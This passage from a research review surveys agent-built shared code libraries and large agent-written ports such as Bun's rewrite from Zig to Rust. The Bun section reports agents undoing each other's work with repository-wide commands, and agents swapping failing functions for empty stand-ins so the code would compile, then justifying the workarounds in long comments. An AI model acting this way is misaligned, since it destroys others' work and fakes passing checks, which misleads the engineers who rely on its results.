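As in Librarian, the summaries help match code that does the same job in different ways. In one group of websites, several applications had their own code for saving information in the visitor's browser. The system replaced these versions with one function, `useLocalStorage`, which each application could use with two lines of code.

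The system uses a language model to judge which functions are worth sharing, whereas DreamCoder and Librarian choose functions by description length. It only shares functions that at least two applications use.

### What the shared library changed

The researchers tested the system on three groups of eight websites and five groups of four AI research papers, whose methods the agents had to reproduce in code. All versions used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In one simpler version, a single agent had to find shared code, extract it and update the applications, without summaries or other guidance. The researchers also ran Librarian on the finished applications.

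For websites, function means the share of tests passed, with half credit for partial success. For papers, it is a language model's score for how much of the method the code implements. Cost is relative to writing the applications separately:

| Applications and method | Lines of code | Verbosity | Erosion | Function | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Websites, separate | 9,393 | 16.0% | 10.3% | 76.0% | 1.0 |
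| Websites, Librarian | 8,973 | 14.7% | 13.5% | 75.8% | 5.9 |
| Websites, unguided extraction | 9,133 | 14.1% | 15.7% | 77.0% | 3.1 |
| Websites, full system | 8,552 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 77.2% | 8.3 |
| Papers, separate | 6,578 | 86.7% | 25.6% | 46.9% | 1.0 |
| Papers, Librarian | 6,551 | 86.3% | 25.3% | 45.9% | 3.2 |
| Papers, unguided extraction | 6,445 | 85.8% | 28.8% | 48.0% | 1.7 |
| Papers, full system | 6,252 | 84.9% | 22.9% | 48.1% | 3.1 |

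The full system made the websites 9% shorter and cut their verbosity by more than a third. The effect on the papers was smaller. None of the differences in function is statistically significant. The system cost up to eight times as much as writing the applications separately, although with this cheap model that was only about 45 cents for eight websites.

Unguided extraction made the code slightly shorter but increased erosion in both domains. The researchers suggest that this extraction concentrated complexity in the shared components. A contact form that serves eight websites, for example, may need a branch for each site's special case. The full system avoided this increase, but its erosion was not significantly lower than that of separately written applications.

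Finding more shared code isn't enough to fix the problem. Adding the summaries to the unguided version increased its website library from 447 lines to 815, but the share of tests passed fell from 77.0% to 73.0%. Each extraction can break an application that already works. In the full system, pass rates also fell when the agent that updates the applications didn't get the list of dependent files. Without the list, the agent sometimes left old, unused code behind.

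On average, a website library offered 13.3 components, and 10.8 of them appeared in at least three of the eight applications. This is much stronger evidence of reuse than the audits found for LEGO-Prover, but the comparison favors the website libraries because an agent had inserted the calls into the applications.

Some of the savings don't require a library. When Claude Code wrote the websites separately with the same language model, it produced 8,712 lines, only 2% more than the full system, and passed 78.2% of the tests. Its code was more repetitive, with a verbosity of 13.5%.

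The improvement in structure is also fragile. With another model, MiniMax-M3, the full system again reduced the number of lines and the verbosity, but erosion rose from 11.2% to 12.7%. The researchers then tried 16 websites chosen to have as little in common as possible. The system shortened their code by 20%, but erosion rose from 18.9% to 24.8% and the share of tests passed fell from 69.0% to 65.9%. Like DreamCoder, the system seems to need problems that have enough in common.

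### Changing a rule in every application

Shared code should pay off when the same change affects many applications. To test this, the researchers wrote one new policy for each group of finished websites. Under one of them, every contact form had to reject invalid email addresses, keep what the visitor had typed, and confirm a successful submission on the same page. An agent then updated the websites:

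| How the websites were built | Lines added | Original behaviour intact | New behaviour correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separately | 936 | 77.9% | 81.9% |
| Librarian | 522 | 74.0% | 76.9% |
| Unguided extraction | 632 | 76.9% | 82.9% |
| Full system | 256 | 77.4% | 80.0% |

The full system's websites needed 73% fewer new lines and had similar test results. For the email rule, the agents working on separate websites wrote the same check four times. With the library, the agent added it once to the shared form, and five of the six affected websites needed no edits of their own.

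This is the clearest benefit in the study, but the conditions favoured the library. The researchers chose policies that applied to several websites, and a single agent updated all the websites that shared a library. Each website without a shared library had its own agent, which wasn't allowed to create shared code. This difference can't explain the full system's lead over Librarian and unguided extraction, since they also used one agent for the whole group.

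The experiment covers one round of changes and counts lines instead of money, so it doesn't show how many changes would recover the cost of building the library. The line count also leaves out the risk that a faulty edit to the library breaks every application that uses it.

### Libraries that agents design for other agents

An agent can also design a library before anyone has written the programs that will use it. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 15 such tasks in four programming languages, including one to design a library for reading command-line options. Three cheaper agents then used each library to write programs, with 242 programming problems in all. Their instructions were to read the documentation and rely on the library as much as possible.

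Simplicity compares the size and complexity of each program with an expert's version. A score of 100 means that the program is at least as simple as the expert's, and 50 means that it is about twice as large and complex:

| Library | Tests passed | Simplicity | Cost per program |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 86.4% | 46.3 | $0.098 |
| Written by people | 85.4% | 61.5 | $0.240 |
| Designed by Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.6% | 64.5 | $0.174 |
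| Designed by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.9% | 42.0 | $0.175 |

Compared with having no library, a good library made programs much simpler and a poor one made them more complicated. Neither had much effect on correctness. Even with the best library, each program cost more to write than without one, and designing the library added roughly $10.

In 11 of the 15 tasks, the designers largely reproduced the abstractions of the existing human-written library. They could choose suitable abstractions for well-known jobs, but this is weak evidence that they could find new ones. Interfaces were a bigger problem. Orlanski and colleagues examined 810 programs that were longer than the expert's and failed some tests. In 64% of them, the main reason for the extra code was that a library function was too rigid or took too much code to use. A missing function was the main reason in only 14%.

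The agents writing the programs also had trouble finding what a library offered. GPT-5.6 Luna tended to search for function names it expected, so it missed features it didn't know about. When its instructions only asked it to use the library and write little code, it didn't open the library at all in 24% of attempts.

In both RepoReuse and Super Library Agent, agents often need a short description of the available functions before they use them. Super Library Agent provides one-sentence summaries of the functions in both the library and the applications. But RepoReuse shows that an agent may write its own version of a function even when it has information about the existing one. Super Library Agent has another agent replace these duplicates afterwards, which is the main reason for its high cost.

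### Do libraries let agents build more?

RepoReuse can't show whether a library lets agents write programs they couldn't write without one, because all its agents worked in repositories full of existing code. But Super Library Agent compared applications built with and without a library, and they worked about equally well.

Another experiment in *Super Library Agent* looks more promising. The researchers gave an ordinary coding agent a finished library and had it build eight websites. It passed 84.4% of the tests, compared with 81.0% without the library, and wrote 11% less code, even counting the library. But the library came from earlier versions of the same eight websites, so it already contained parts of their solutions. The result shows that an agent can benefit from a library made for its task, but not that the benefit extends to new websites. The comparison also leaves out the resources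 used to build the library.

The results for agent-designed libraries are more direct because the same agents wrote the same programs with and without a library. They passed almost the same share of tests either way. However, Orlanski and colleagues included only problems that agents could reasonably solve without a library, so their benchmark can't identify programs that agents can write only with one. To find such programs, researchers would need tasks that agents usually fail without a library, even when the resources needed to build it go to extra attempts instead.

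## Large programs written by agents without a learned library

In 2026, coding agents produced several programs with hundreds of thousands of lines of code, apparently without a system like DreamCoder or Librarian. This suggests that software of that size does not require a learned library. Two of the largest are ports, which translate an existing program into another programming language.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

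Bun is a widely used tool for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude agents translated Bun from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner, who created Bun, supervised the agents alone and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so this account comes from an interested party.

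The purpose was to prevent memory bugs, such as using memory after the program has released it. Rust's compiler rejects most code with such bugs, while Zig relies on the programmer to avoid them.

Sumner kept Bun's architecture and wanted the Rust code to look like a mechanical translation. Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Rust's compiler has to know how long a program will need each value, so agents traced every field of every data structure through the Zig code and recorded in a table how long each one was needed.

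The guide and the table are the closest thing in the project to a learned library, because agents wrote them once and used them for every file. But like most agent skills, they contain advice instead of functions a program can call.

Bun's existing tests served as the specification. They are written in TypeScript, so they didn't have to be changed to check the Rust version. The suite had 60,624 tests on Linux, with nearly 1.39 million individual checks.

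After a trial on three files, the agents translated the rest in a repeating cycle. One agent wrote the Rust version of a file, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a fourth made the corrections. At peak, 64 agents worked in four copies of the repository and wrote about 1,300 lines per minute.

None of this code worked at first. Sumner wanted to divide it into about 100 separately compiled parts, but many of them had circular dependencies. Agents worked out where to move the code involved and moved it, after which the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The agents fixed these part by part, got Bun's basic commands to run, and then worked through the failing tests. In two days, the number of failing test files on Bun's test servers fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms.

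### What went wrong and what it cost

Within minutes of starting the full translation, agents were undoing each other's work with commands that affected the whole repository. Later, when Sumner told them to make all the parts compile, some replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Each time, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification.

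The tests missed at least 19 mistakes, which came to light after the merge and have since been fixed. Many involved code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Here is one, slightly simplified:

```text
Zig:   assert(insertStale(file) == index)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == index)
```

Both lines add a file to the list that Bun's development server has to reload, and check its position. Zig runs the line in every version of the program, but Rust leaves a `debug_assert!` and everything inside it out of the released version, so the released Bun no longer added the file. Automatic reloading then failed in some projects, although it still worked in the debug version.

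Another mistake was in `pretty`, a shared function that turns markers such as `<r>` into colours. The Zig version processed only the message template, but the Rust version processed the finished message, including inserted text, so one command printed the package name `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr`. A mistake in a shared function can affect every command that uses it.

At Anthropic's normal prices, the work up to the merge would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that it would have taken three engineers who knew Bun well about a year. The agents read roughly 113 tokens for every token they wrote, and they wrote nearly 900 tokens for each of the roughly 780,000 lines now in Bun's Rust code. A line of code rarely has more than a few dozen tokens, so most of the output must have gone into reasoning, reviews and code the agents later replaced.

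### GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub ported a program of similar size, the Copilot runtime, while its engineers kept adding features to it. The runtime manages the sessions, tools and model calls of GitHub's coding agents. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) is a first-hand account by the engineer who led the port. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), agents turned the TypeScript runtime into more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. The tokens cost around $120,000, and the work took about three weeks of Toub's time. Toub estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

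The engineers replaced the old runtime one component at a time. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) explains that they used N-API, an interface that lets JavaScript programs call code in other languages, so old and new components could work together. The port took 128 pull requests, and GitHub shipped 135 releases in the meantime.

As in Bun, the old program provided both the components and a way to check them. Downie (2026) reports in *Making the migration affordable* that the existing end-to-end tests, which check the complete program, ran against the new code throughout. For the component that coordinates sessions, Toub divided the work among 15 agent sessions, each on its own branch of the repository.

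GitHub advertised the result as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only "in a narrow sense", because other engineers connected the runtime to the products that use it and reviewed the work. Nobody read all 800,000 lines. In GitHub's benchmarks, the new runtime was 3 to 6 times faster as a separate process and 6 to 21 times faster inside another program. These results show that the port achieved its purpose, but the benchmarks don't measure how easy the new code will be to change.

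Rewrites commonly take longer than expected because the old program gains features that the new one then has to copy. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month rewrite can take two years for this reason. Bun's port was too short for this to matter much, and GitHub's engineers avoided the problem by putting each new component straight into the product. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) reports that Microsoft also replaced software while people were using it, moving the program behind Copilot Cowork from Python to Rust.

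### Programs without an original to translate

Agents have also written large programs without translating existing code. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described a C compiler that 16 parallel copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Rust. The compiler had about 100,000 lines, took two weeks to write, and cost just under $20,000. It could compile the Linux kernel for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the test suites Carlini tried.

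The compiler relied on GCC, an established compiler, for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own assembler and linker were still unreliable. Even with all its optimisations on, it produced slower programs than GCC did with none. Towards the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini also found that the agents, which started without a learned library, kept rewriting functions that already existed, and gave one agent the job of finding and merging the duplicates.

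Carlini also used GCC to divide the work among the agents. At first, every agent that tried to compile Linux ran into the same bug and overwrote the others' fixes. He then had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and left the rest to the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to be in the files the new compiler had handled, so different agents could work on different bugs.

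A second example is vinext, a replacement for the web framework Next.js. sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite* reports that one engineer directed more than 800 agent sessions over about a week, for roughly $1,100. When the engineer announced vinext, it covered 94% of the functions Next.js offers programmers, and a US government website was already using it. In the announcement, the engineer lists four conditions for this success and warns that without any one of them "this doesn't work nearly as well." The first is a well-specified target, which Next.js was because it has extensive documentation.

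The table shows what the agents in each project could rely on:

| Project | What already existed | Main check | Time | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Bun | Complete program in Zig | 60,624 existing tests | 11 days | $165,000 |
| Copilot runtime | Complete program in TypeScript | Existing end-to-end tests | 14.5 weeks | $120,000 |
| C compiler | Definition of the C language | Existing tests and GCC | 2 weeks | $20,000 |
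| vinext | Documentation of Next.js | 1,700 unit tests and 380 end-to-end tests | 1 week | $1,100 |

All four projects had a precise target before the agents began. Engineer's Codex argues that entirely new software is harder because nobody can fully specify it in advance. Developers of new software have to decide which functions should exist, and they often change their minds after trying an early version.

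SlopCodeBench, which hides later requirements from its agents, is closer to that situation. Its programs are much smaller than Bun, but even GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the Bun port, failed most of the stages. Program size is therefore a poor measure of difficulty for agents, and a clear specification and good tests can matter more.

### Models, tests, modules and human-made libraries

Better models partly explain these results. Sumner didn't expect the port to work and tried it mainly to test a new model. Carlini had given the compiler task to several generations of Claude. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large collections of tests but couldn't compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 produced one that compiled Linux. The way of organising the agents may have changed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect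 of the model, but the improvement did not come from a library that grew from one attempt to the next.

Early checks also clearly mattered. Bun's agents reviewed each file as they wrote it, the Rust compiler then checked each part, and the tests checked the behaviour. This resembles the earlier example of testing a program's parts separately, although Bun's parts were far from independent. The compiler's 16,000 errors were useful because each pointed to a specific line that an agent could fix.

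Dividing programs into modules let many agents work at once, but the modules were not always fully separated beforehand. Sumner tried to untangle Bun's circular dependencies before the port began, but the agents had to finish untangling them. They therefore made some decisions about structure themselves, within a design that people had created.

Bun and vinext also build on large libraries written by people. About 20% of Bun's own code is in C++, and Bun includes JavaScriptCore (the JavaScript engine in Apple's Safari browser), the database SQLite and the cryptography library BoringSSL. The agents didn't rewrite any of these. By contrast, Carlini's compiler uses only Rust's standard library, but it is also a much smaller program.

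No one has repeated these projects with one of the factors removed, so how much each contributed is unknown. That experiment would be expensive for a program as large as Bun, but a 10,000-line program would be enough to compare agents with and without early tests, or with and without a library learned from similar programs.

### Abstractions inside the model

Another possibility is that language models already contain many of the abstractions that DreamCoder had to learn. A model trained on thousands of sorting programs may not need a library function for sorting. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, looked for such abstractions in the internal activity of open models.

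The researchers first tested whether a model works out what to write before it starts writing. Each prompt described a program and ended with the same formatting instruction. After the model had read the whole prompt, they blocked its access to the description, so it could use only the numbers it had stored while reading that instruction. Across 26 models and 31 tasks in ten programming languages, the best coding models could still write many of the programs correctly.

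The researchers then proposed that this stored state, Z, is approximately a sum:

Z(f, λ, s) ≈ Z₀ + Z_F(f) + Z_L(λ) + Z_S(s)

Here f is what the program computes, λ is the programming language, and s is the strategy, which in these experiments is either a loop or recursion. Z₀ is whatever all the tasks have in common.

If the formula is right, the difference between the model's states for two functions should be the same in every language. Suppose a model has read a request for a Rust program that adds the digits of a number. The researchers calculate the average difference between the states for multiplying digits and for adding them, using only prompts in other languages, such as Java and C. When they add this difference to the state for the Rust request, the model should write a Rust program that multiplies the digits instead.

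This generally worked in three language models that scored well on the first test, and in RWKV-7, which has a different design. Changing the programming language also worked. The researchers could also start from a prompt that named neither a function nor a language and add both. Setting the function, language and strategy at once was much harder. The changes did not have this effect on Pythia, an older model with little training on code.

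In another experiment, the models saw a complete program as an example. When Gemma-4-31B could look back at the example, it copied it exactly in 39 of 40 cases. When it couldn't, it still wrote a correct program in 31 cases, but never an identical one. This suggests that it had stored what the program does rather than its text. RWKV-7, however, reproduced the example exactly in 35 of 40 cases even when the researchers transferred only its stored state to a new prompt.

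Christensen and colleagues suggest that models learn shared representations because sharing saves space, much as a shared function shortens a collection of programs. Suppose 20 programming languages have one mechanism in common that takes 10 dimensions to represent, and each language needs 5 more of its own. A model that stores the mechanism separately for each language needs 20 × (10 + 5) = 300 dimensions in total, while a model that stores it once needs 10 + 20 × 5 = 110.

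They tested this idea by training small models on artificial data with the same kind of shared structure. Adding a function and a language together worked 99% of the time in models that could attend to only a few previous tokens, but 9% of the time in models that could attend to all of them, although both kinds predicted the data about equally well. The models that could attend to everything may store the shared structure somewhere else, or not at all. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment doesn't establish why large language models form such representations.

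The study gives good evidence that models reuse the idea of a computation across languages, which would help with a port, but very little evidence about large programs. The main interventions used only four tasks, each a single function on the digits of a number. For 482, the correct answers are 14 (the sum), 64 (the product), 3 (the number of even digits) and 84 (the sum of the squares). The researchers chose tasks that the models could already solve without access to the description, and in the main tests the prompts described each task in the same words. None of the programs had to call functions from an existing project.

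A model may know a general technique, such as graph search, from its training, but it still has to find out whether a particular repository has a function for it, what the function is called and which arguments it takes. In RepoReuse, agents often reimplemented a function even after reading the existing one.

### What a port inherits from the original

Bun's agents didn't have to decide which functions the program needed. The Zig version has a function called `canMergeSymbols`, which decides what happens when two parts of a program use the same name. The Rust version has `can_merge_symbol_kinds`, with the same checks in the same order and the same comments. Sumner says anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the Rust code. Part of this design is older than Bun, which began as a line-by-line port of esbuild, a JavaScript tool written in Go.

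Bun therefore already had something like a hierarchical library, which people had built over several years. The port shows that agents can produce a very large program without learning a library automatically. It doesn't show that they could have done so without layers of shared functions, or that they would have found good ones themselves. Carlini's compiler is better evidence on this last point because the agents had no code to copy. However, compilers are among the best-understood kinds of software, and textbooks describe a standard way to divide them into stages.

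Agents can also copy mistakes when they port a program. Bun's module loader stores file names in blocks of memory, and its Zig code had an error that could make it reach one place past the end of a list. The agents copied this error and also left in a temporary block size of 64, where the original had 2,048. The smaller blocks reduced the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, which triggered the copied error.

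Some evidence suggests that the new Bun works well in practice. Version 1.4.0 fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and Willison found signs of it in an installed copy. Some of these improvements came from further work after the port, but Sumner credits Rust's automatic memory clean-up with making that work easier.

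It is harder to tell how easily people and agents can change the new code. When Sumner published the account, the Rust version was only two months old. About 4% of it was in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't make all its usual guarantees, and the team still planned to rewrite much of the code in a more natural Rust style. Tests of current behaviour can't measure how hard the code will be to change. In Super Library Agent's experiment, a shared library made little difference to test results but greatly reduced the code needed for a later change.

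Other old software may also be harder to port than Bun. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* criticises a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code." It calls the idea that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines within months dangerously naive. Bun's port was faster than Microsoft's goal, at about three weeks per million lines. But Bun had a thorough test suite and a supervisor who had written much of the original code, and many old systems lack these. Without them, agents have to infer a program's intended behaviour from its code, and Engineer's Codex warns that an old system's hidden behaviour is "exactly what agents miss."
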